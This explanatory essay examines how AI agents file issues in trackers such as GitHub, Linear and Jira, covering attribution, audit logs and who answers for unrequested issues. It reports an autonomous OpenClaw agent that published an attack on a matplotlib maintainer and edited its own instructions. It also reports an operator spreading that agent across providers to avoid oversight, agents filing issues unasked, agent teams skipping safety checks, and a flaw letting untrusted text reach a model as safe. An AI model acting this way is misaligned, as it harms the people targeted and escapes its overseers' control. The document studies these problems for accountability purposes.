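In June 2026 GitHub disclosed a flaw in the lockdown mode of its MCP server, which affected versions from 0.22.0 until the fix in 1.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026). When several people used the same copy of the server, it checked everyone's access with the credentials of whoever had connected first. The check could therefore give the other users wrong results and let text from untrusted authors reach the model as though it were safe. If the first person's token expired, the check failed for everyone until somebody restarted the server.

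The advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, rates the flaw as medium severity, 6 out of 10. The flaw affected the kind of shared server GitHub intended lockdown for, and a user who had turned lockdown on had no obvious sign that it wasn't working. If planted text had reached an agent that could write with the user's full access, there might have been nothing else to stop it. A limit of one queued issue per run would still have applied, because a different program enforces it.

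## Whose name does an agent's issue carry, and what record remains?

Identities in a tracker can get mixed up in a more ordinary way than they did with GitHub's lockdown mode. If the checkout agent files SEARCH-412 with the developer's token, the search team sees the developer's name on an issue the developer may never have read.

An agent can file issues under the account of the person it works for, its own account, or a service account that several people or agents share. The choice affects what the search team sees, where the agent can write, and what an administrator can find out afterwards.

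### The developer's account

An agent in a code editor usually acts through the developer's account, using the token issued when the developer signed in. According to Linear's *OAuth actor authorization*, actions taken with such a token appear to come from that user unless the application requests a different mode. The agent also gets the developer's permissions, though since 3 December 2026 a Linear user can limit an MCP connection's read and write access to chosen teams (Releasebot, *Linear Release Notes*, 2026).

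Jira works in much the same way. Atlassian promises that its MCP server never gives an agent more access than the user has. In *Is it possible to create an issue as the "Application"*, Brewer asked Atlassian's developer forum how to create an issue as his app instead of as the signed-in user. A reply confirmed that the documentation gives no way to do this with that kind of sign-in. Nobody can correct the name later, because Jira's Creator field is read-only, according to a reply in *Jira issue always shows “Created by app” instead of user*.

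On GitHub, an issue filed with a personal access token carries the token owner's name, which is why Codex's report to Wokwi looked like nibzard's own. When a registered GitHub App acts for a person, GitHub can add a small badge next to their picture, so what a reader sees depends on how the host signed in.

None of the three companies documents a visible mark on every issue filed through MCP. The guide to Linear's *MCP server* covers sign-in, team access and read-only connections but mentions no such mark. Linear can evidently identify these issues, since it counts them under "Agents & MCP". Linear's *Text attribution and agent-assisted editing* (2026) announced author names that let readers check whether a colleague or a loop wrote part of a document or project description, but it doesn't mention issues.

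Atlassian keeps this information in the organisation's audit log instead. On all plans, its server adds an entry for every tool call, with the tool, the action and the user. An administrator can therefore find out that SEARCH-412 came through MCP, but the search team, which has to decide how far to trust the issue, sees only the developer's name.

The log has less information about who has connected an agent. Atlassian's support page describes an entry, available with a paid security product, for the first person who authorises the MCP app, but none for anyone after that. According to a customer request to Atlassian, *Enhance Audit Logs*, the log doesn't record these connections at all. Either way, an administrator who wants a list of connected employees has to work it out from the tool calls.

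### An account of the agent's own

Linear's alternative mode, `actor=app`, creates a separate user for the agent. In *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*, Senthil Nathan explains that the developer requests the permissions the agent needs, and the person who installs it chooses which teams it can access. Linear marks the account as an agent, so the search team would know that no colleague had written SEARCH-412. According to Linear's *Agent platform*, the agent has a page that shows its issue activity, and it can't sign in to the app or manage users.

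A drawback of separate permissions is that anyone with access to one of the agent's teams can use the agent, which may also have access to other teams. Unless the agent checks who is asking, it could copy something from another team's private issues into an issue that person can read.

In Linear, issues are assigned to a person, who remains responsible for the work, and delegated to an agent, which carries it out. Senthil Nathan writes that before this change, users sometimes saw an agent with dozens of assigned issues and didn't know whom to talk to if they disagreed with what it was doing. Delegation solves this problem for work that somebody hands to an agent, but it doesn't help much with an issue the agent has just created, which may have an agent as its author and no assignee until somebody on the search team triages it.

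Linear's agent session, a record of one piece of an agent's work, is more useful for tracing a new issue. According to a copy of Linear's API data definitions in lineark, a third-party toolkit, a session can contain the user's prompts, the agent's thoughts and its tool calls with their results. It also has a field for the person responsible, which is empty if an automation or another agent started the session and no person was responsible. With this record, somebody could often tell whether an issue was requested, unrequested or triggered.

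An agent in a code editor that connects through MCP doesn't need a Linear session, so there may be no session to check. Even if a session exists, the person it names may not have asked for anything. When a triage rule hands an issue to a third-party agent, Linear starts the session under the identity of the teammate the system assigned automatically, according to Linear's *Assign and delegate issues*.

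Linear's own automations leave a run history, which since December has included an overview of all the changes and messages from each run. For an issue created by one of these automations, this is probably the best record available, because it shows what else the agent did in the same run.

In Jira, agents appear in the assignee field alongside people. Atlassian promises in *Your Jira board just got a new kind of teammate* that every action they take is visible and traceable. TechInformed reports that Jira records agents' approved updates in the same history as people's changes. Both descriptions apply to agents that work inside Jira, not to a code editor that connects from outside.

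GitHub has published the most detailed log fields, but these are for its own agent, Copilot. An enterprise owner can filter the audit log for Copilot's actions over the last 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* includes fields that mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the session and name the person who started it. The fields for other software are more general. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* includes the type of access, the token's identifier and the name that the connecting program gave for itself. An owner could use these to tell access by token from access through a browser, but a maintainer who reads the issue can't see them.

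### A shared service account

Some agents run when nobody is there to sign in, such as overnight on a company's server. Atlassian lets these agents use an API token, but warns that the audit log will then show the account behind the token and may have no separate entries for the people using the agent. It advises companies to give the account as few permissions as possible and review its activity regularly. Administrators can also turn off API token sign-in.

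Linear offers a similar token that an application can obtain without any user. According to Linear's *OAuth 2.0 authentication*, the token lasts 30 days and initially covers every public team in the workspace, though an administrator can change the teams later. If only one agent uses the token, the agent still has its own account. If ten automations share it, the search team can see that software filed SEARCH-412 but not which automation did.

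Even when an agent has its own account, it can be unclear who requested an issue. Claude Tag lets employees ask Claude to file tickets from a chat thread, and Anthropic tells companies that use it to give Claude a dedicated seat in Linear rather than use an employee's account. The name on the issue then shows that Claude filed it, but not which colleague asked.

Anthropic says this is so that Claude's activity will show under that seat in Linear's audit log. Linear's *Audit log* describes a narrower record, covering account access, subscriptions and settings changes, that is kept for 90 days and open only to workspace owners on the Enterprise plan. The description doesn't mention new issues, so the issue's own activity feed is probably a better place to look.

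Linear also lets an application supply a person's name and picture for the issues it creates, and the name appears as "User (via Application)". Linear intends this for people in another system who have no Linear account. The application sends the name as text, so readers have to trust the application to get it right.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, every workflow in a project can file issues under the same standard bot account, so readers need the title prefix and labels to tell which workflow filed an issue.

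### SEARCH-412 under each identity

The table shows what someone could learn about SEARCH-412 in each case, including from logs that only an administrator can read.

| Question | Developer's account | Agent's own account | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an agent file it? | Not from the name; an administrator may be able to tell | Yes | Software did, but perhaps not an agent |
| Which agent? | Sometimes, from the name of the connecting program | Yes | Only if a label or the text identifies it |
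| Which model? | Usually not | Only if the agent or its session records it | Usually not |
| Whose instruction? | The log has the developer's name, but not the instruction | Yes, if a session records who started it and the prompt | Usually not |
| What had the agent read? | No | Partly, if the session includes its tool calls | No |
| Who approved the issue? | No | Only if the approval took place in the tracker | No |

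The developer's account is the worst of the three for separating requested issues from unrequested ones. Suppose that on Monday the developer asks for a checkout repair and the agent files SEARCH-412 unasked. On Tuesday the developer tells the agent to report a failing search test, and it files an issue with the same wording. Both calls use the same token and tool, so Jira's audit log would contain the same user, tool and action for each, and both issues would carry the developer's name. The records would differ only in time, so nobody could tell from them which issue the developer requested. The evidence is in the conversation on the developer's machine, and the developer may delete it.

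A borrowed account also makes it hard to tell whether a person was involved at all. The owner of the account that altered Fedora's bug reports said the credentials had been compromised. Each edit would carry the same account name whether the owner, the owner's agent or a thief had made it.

Giving the agent its own account would stop the search team from mistaking SEARCH-412 for a colleague's report, but it wouldn't distinguish Monday's issue from Tuesday's, since both would carry the agent's name. To distinguish them, a reader needs a link from the new issue to the original instruction. A reader who saw that a session began with "fix the checkout" and ended with a bug report about search could tell the two apart in a few seconds.

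### Proposals for better records

The easiest improvement would be for trackers to display information they already receive, such as the application's name in an MCP request. A tracker could store this with the issue and show "filed through ExampleEditor" under the title. The client chooses the name, so it could be false, and the label wouldn't reveal the model or the instruction. But the search team could see that software had sent the issue, and the label would reveal nothing about the developer except their choice of editor.

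In a more ambitious proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier, with information about the system available to those who deal with it. For SEARCH-412, the identifier could lead to the agent, its version and the run that created the issue. Companies that operate agents would have to issue the identifiers and keep the information up to date. An identifier that stays the same across several services would also reduce privacy by letting them link a person's activities. Enterprises can already use a limited version of this idea, GitHub's session identifier for Copilot.

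Atlassian announced its Agentic Multiplayer Protocol in October. Under the protocol, administrators give each agent an identity with a defined authority and scope, according to *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work side by side* (Dotson, 2026). It is a feature of one company's platform, so it wouldn't by itself identify an agent to other trackers.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link an agent to a person that others can check. It would extend OAuth and a related sign-in standard with credentials for the agent and a token that states which user authorised it and for what. Since 2020, an OAuth extension has allowed a token to name both the user and the party acting for that user. The search team could then see "the checkout agent, for this developer" instead of only one of those names.

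Each host, identity provider and tracker would have to support the new credentials, which would reveal whose agent it was to every service the agent used. No tracker seems to show readers this kind of delegation yet. The token would also show only that the developer had allowed the agent to create issues, which was true on both Monday and Tuesday. It could distinguish the two days only if the developer issued a new, narrower token for each task.

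Some companies are removing steps at which a person might make that choice. A beta feature in Linear lets employees of companies that also use Claude connect the two without a separate sign-in or consent screen. Administrators gain central control over access, but the developer may never be asked whether Claude can write to the tracker.

Tracing would help show what the agent had read. The first program in a chain creates a random identifier and passes it along with each request, and every service stores it in its own log. Somebody can later search for that identifier and put the steps in order. Trace Context, a web standard, already defines how to pass the identifier on, and operators of ordinary web services commonly use such traces to find faults. If the checkout agent's host and all its MCP servers passed on and logged an identifier in this way, an investigator could follow the run from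 the developer's prompt through the test output to SEARCH-412.

If any service fails to pass the identifier on, the link to the person who started the work is lost. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, a blog post from a security company, points out that this can happen at every step from one connector or app to the next. The identifier also doesn't show what the agent read. To recover that, the services have to keep the contents of their tool calls, which may include customers' complaints, source code or an employee's salary. The log then becomes another place from which private information can leak.

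GitHub is testing a log of this kind for Copilot in a public preview for some enterprise customers. It streams a record of each request to Copilot's API and each response, with the user's identifier and up to a megabyte of data. These records could show much of what the model received before it filed an issue. They could also give employers an extensive record of what their developers typed.

### How often people disclose AI's part

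When an agent uses a person's account, readers often can't tell unless somebody discloses it. The best measurements cover commits (saved code changes), not issues. In 5,682 GitHub repositories behind widely used software packages, 5.3 per cent of commits in July 2026 carried an explicit sign of AI involvement, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2025. Nearly all the increase came from lines that credit an AI tool, while the share of commits under an agent's own name hardly changed.

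Whether an agent's work is credited seems to depend largely on how the tool is built. Claude Code adds a credit line by default, so a developer has to remove it to hide the tool's part. Commits crediting Claude Code rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, while those crediting Cursor rose from 1 to 48 and those crediting Copilot from 1 to 2. Greater openness among developers would probably have affected all three tools.

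The 5.3 per cent is a share of all commits, so it is not the rate at which people disclose AI use. That rate depends on how many commits involved AI. If 10 per cent did, people disclosed AI use in about half of those commits, but if 50 per cent did, they disclosed it in only about a tenth. Amplifying's estimates of agents' pull requests have the same problem.

None of these figures measure issues. The nearest equivalent is in *Copilot or Culprit?*, which found evidence of AI in 8.3 per cent of the recent bug reports it examined, though in some cases the evidence was only a maintainer's suspicion. The curl reporters who stopped declaring their use of AI had reason to, since maintainers were rejecting a lot of nonsensical AI-written reports at the time. An employee whose agent files a bug in the company's tracker has less reason to hide this, but may not know there is anything to disclose.

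## Who answers for work that no person asked for?

Suppose SEARCH-412 turns out to be wrong and the search team has lost an afternoon on it. Even with a perfect record of which agent filed it and in which session, the team wouldn't know who has to answer for it. "Accountable" can mean at least three things here, and often a different person is accountable in each sense.

Someone who can *explain* an issue can say why it exists and what evidence supports it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect this explanation when something goes wrong, and complex systems make it harder to give. Someone with a duty to *follow up* has to answer questions, correct mistakes and make sure somebody fixes or closes the issue. Someone who *bears the consequences* has to make up for the harm, or loses money, reputation or access because of it.

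| Kind of issue | Who can explain it | Who should follow it up | Who can fairly be asked to make good the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The person who asked for it | That person, until another team accepts it | That person or their employer |
| Unrequested | The developer knows the original task, but only the session shows why the agent filed the issue | Nobody has agreed to | Mainly the employer, since the developer never decided to file it |
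| Triggered | Whoever set up the run knows its purpose, but not why it produced this issue | That person, if they still work there | The employer, and whoever set careless limits |

For SEARCH-412, the developer has the session and can explain the most. The search team knows the code and is best placed to follow up. The company bears the loss of the afternoon's work. If they all assume that one party must explain, follow up and bear the loss, each has good reason to think that party is someone else.

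### When nobody had enough control

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some machines' actions. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine has a manual that specifies what it will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.

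Machines that learn while they operate don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly blamed for what they do. Society won't give up these machines, so it has to deal with a "responsibility gap".

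Triggered issues fit this description quite well. No manual lists the issues that an agent will file, and nobody watches it run overnight. Matthias notes that if an expert could check every result of an automatic cancer diagnosis, nobody would need the machine, and much the same is true of an agent that files issues overnight.

But his conclusion is too strong for issue trackers. The maintainer of a nightly workflow can't predict the text of tonight's issue, but does decide whether the agent may file one, how many it may file, and whether a coding agent can act on them before a person has read them. That control is enough to make the maintainer responsible for a flood of issues, though perhaps not for one mistaken sentence. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He also counts supervision as impossible when it costs too much,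 but people who let an agent file issues unsupervised have usually chosen to do so to save time.

### When the nearest person gets the blame

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

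After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps needed to cool the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. When Elish wrote, the person facing possible criminal charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch until something went wrong, which Elish notes people are bad at doing.

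Approval prompts give developers a similar job, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did it badly. A company that blamed a leak on the developer who clicked "approve" would be treating that developer as a crumple zone. The name on the issue makes this more tempting, because everyone can see it but few people can see the agent's configuration.

Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software, and the press blamed the machine rather than the technicians. The case supports reading an agent's session record before deciding who was careless about an issue it created. Elish examines only a few famous accidents and how the public saw them, so the article can't show how often people blame the wrong person.

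### The candidates

The person whose account the agent used is the easiest to find. They gave the agent access, they may still have the session, and knowing that their name will appear gives them a reason to supervise it. This is a strong case for holding them responsible for an issue they requested, but a much weaker one for SEARCH-412, because the developer may not know that the issue exists. The host could easily fix part of this by making the agent list every issue it filed in its closing message. It is fair to expect a developer who has read about SEARCH-412 there to withdraw it or answer questions about it.

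Whoever configured the agent is best placed to answer for a triggered issue, because they chose the agent's instructions, permissions and schedule and can change them to prevent the same mistake. But this person may have left the company, or may have relied on a default, such as the one that switches on issue creation in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Somebody else may also have changed what happens after an issue is created. If the search team adds a rule that sends urgent issues straight to a coding agent, the search team should answer for that rule.

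The employer gains from the agents' work, decides how much time people get for triage, and can pay for damage. It also still exists after the person who wrote the workflow has left. But a company can explain a particular issue or follow it up only through its staff. Holding the company responsible may settle who pays, but the issue can still sit in the list with nobody working on it. Hobbyists who run agents at home have no employer to hold responsible.

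Only the agent's maker can change how readily the agent files issues for all its customers. The maker should also answer for defects it knew about and didn't disclose, like those in three companies' GitHub agents. But it doesn't know what a given tracker's readers are allowed to see or what the tracker's labels trigger. There may also be several makers, since the model, the host and the MCP server often come from different companies.

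The remaining candidate is the person who accepted the issue at triage. They looked at it, know the product and had the authority to reject it, so accepting it was a real decision. But they may have had only three minutes, and they usually can't see what the agent read. It seems fair to hold them responsible for what they could judge from the issue, such as its priority and whether it was ready for a coding agent. Blaming them for a fabricated log would repeat the mistake Elish describes.

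No single candidate is best for all three kinds of issue. In a workable division, whoever ran or configured the agent answers for an issue until another team accepts it, and a named person on that team then follows it up. The employer should cover any losses and recover them from the maker if the product was defective. This division is a judgement about who has the knowledge and power to act, and no study has compared it with others.

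### An agent that nobody claimed

All of this assumes that the people involved can find one another, which the maintainers of matplotlib couldn't do in February 2026. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for a matplotlib issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a minor performance improvement.

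Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed a code contribution from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw. The project requires a human who can demonstrate understanding of any new code, he explained in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that nobody had claimed the agent and that there was no way to trace its owner. He closed the pull request partly because he had written up the issue for a new programmer to learn from, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

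For the next post on The Shamblog, he examined the agent's GitHub activity. It had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in, which he considered good evidence that it was running autonomously. He asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. The agent had its own account, so everybody knew which agent had published the attack, but the account didn't show who ran it.

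The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". In the statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. When the agent told them about a comment, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They had also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

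A file called a "soul document" defined the agent's personality, with lines such as "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines were added. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

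Even if the most innocent version of events is true, the operator did badly by all three meanings of accountability. They offered a partial explanation that nobody could verify. They kept the agent running for six days after the attack without saying why. Because they stayed anonymous, their reputation suffered little, if any, damage, while Shambaugh spent hours defending his own. An agent that rewrites its own instructions is close to what Matthias had in mind, and the operator may have been unable to foresee this post. But they chose to let it publish without review and could have switched it off at any time. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down.

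That same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that quoted Shambaugh saying things an AI had made up. The site admitted this and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh described this as an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with.

The dispute was over a pull request and a blog post, but the agent also had instructions to respond to issues and could just as easily have filed issues itself.

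### Rules that projects have adopted

Many open-source projects now have rules on this, which generally hold the person who submits the work responsible. Python's rule explicitly covers issues: "The person submitting an issue or PR is responsible for its content". Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* also require contributors to review the AI's work in detail before filing, and expect them to explain it in their own words. Disclosure of AI use is welcome but not required. Maintainers may close unproductive issues whether or not AI wrote them, and may block people who keep opening them.

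LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted its policy after a rise in what it calls nuisance contributions during 2025. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires every contribution to have a human author who attests to its value. A draft in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kleckner, 2026) requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code or text before they ask anyone else to. LLVM's policy page also gives maintainers a standard reply to paste under a doubtful pull request. The reply states that the work "requires additional justification for why it is valuable enough to the project", so the contributor has to provide the explanation.

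Other projects go further. silx's *Policy on generative AI*, which follows the policy of the numerical library NumPy, requires disclosure and forbids agents from submitting pull requests fully autonomously. silx also tells contributors not to use AI to talk to reviewers, so a person should answer reviewers' questions. This is close to the human contact that *Copilot or Culprit?* recommends for bug reports.

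On 23 February, less than two weeks after the dispute became public, developers of Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began voting on whether to adopt Matplotlib's policy. One of them, Jehudi, saw automatic submission by an agent as a natural next step. He proposed softer wording that would let projects ban users whose agents post low-value issues or pull requests while "keeping the path open for good use".

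The little evidence on how well people comply isn't encouraging. Curl's disclosure rule soon failed, and the matplotlib agent ignored a rule that the project had already published. Disclosure is hard to enforce because a maintainer can rarely prove that someone used AI. A ban on unattended agents is hard to enforce for the same reason, and blocking an account does little to stop an anonymous operator who can open another. Python's approach doesn't depend on detecting AI, since a maintainer can ask for an explanation and close the issue if none comes. But this still takes some of the maintainer's time, and an agent can write a plausible explanation.

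Companies can enforce such rules more easily because they know who their employees are. But neither delegation in Linear nor the review step in OpenAI's Symphony gives an unrequested issue an owner when the agent files it.

### Why naming one agent helped

Responsibility can also get lost when agents divide work among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

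No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving money and catching cases. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of the 28. Treating those 27 and discharging the other 73 patients costs 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 a patient.

In the team version, a project manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

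The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out why. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it when they noticed. Each agent kept to its own part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

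Several remedies didn't reliably close the gap, including code review and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. It helped more to tell the manager to make one agent the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification. Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26 percentage points with a lead alone and by 32 with both.

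When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the advantage of having a lead shrank from 26 points to 6. This suggests that the lead helped mainly by making it more likely that an agent would do those three things, though the researchers can't be certain because they randomised the set-ups, not the behaviours. The written specification's effect barely changed after the same adjustment, so the specification probably worked by making the agents more cautious.

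The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again did worse, but diffusion of responsibility explained little of the gap. A lead alone improved the average score by only 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant, while the combined remedy improved it by 8.5 points. All the models came from Anthropic, and both tasks had goals that conflicted by design, unlike most tracker work.

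Another difference is that the agents in these teams tended to leave problems outside their own part alone, whereas the checkout agent reported one. But the study also has a category called deflection, in which an agent acknowledges that something harmful needs fixing and says that a particular colleague should do it. Filing an issue for another team is a proper handoff if someone on that team picks it up, but otherwise it amounts to deflection. A long list of issues filed by agents can make a company seem to be dealing with its problems when each agent has only passed them on.

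A general duty shared by everyone did less than a specific duty given to one agent with the power to act, and this is probably the result that best carries over to trackers. Each agent or workflow would have a named person who can close its issues, change its limits and turn it off. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested an AI agent in that role, and a person would have other work to do. Someone responsible for ten hourly workflows could receive more issues than anyone can read, in which case naming them would only make clear whom to blame.

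### What the law settles

The law sometimes holds one person responsible however much of the work a machine does. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of an aircraft. Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this, although autopilots now do most of the flying. Investigators therefore know who is responsible, but the pilot risks becoming a "crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

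Early signs are that a firm can't escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts. A California statute in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it.

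These rules deal with a firm's duty to the person it harmed. They don't settle how to divide the loss if an agent using a developer's token posts a customer's billing records in a public issue. The developer's employer, the host's maker and the company behind the MCP server could each blame a choice that another made, and their contracts may matter more than any rule about AI. The rules also don't help somebody in Shambaugh's position, who first has to find someone to sue.
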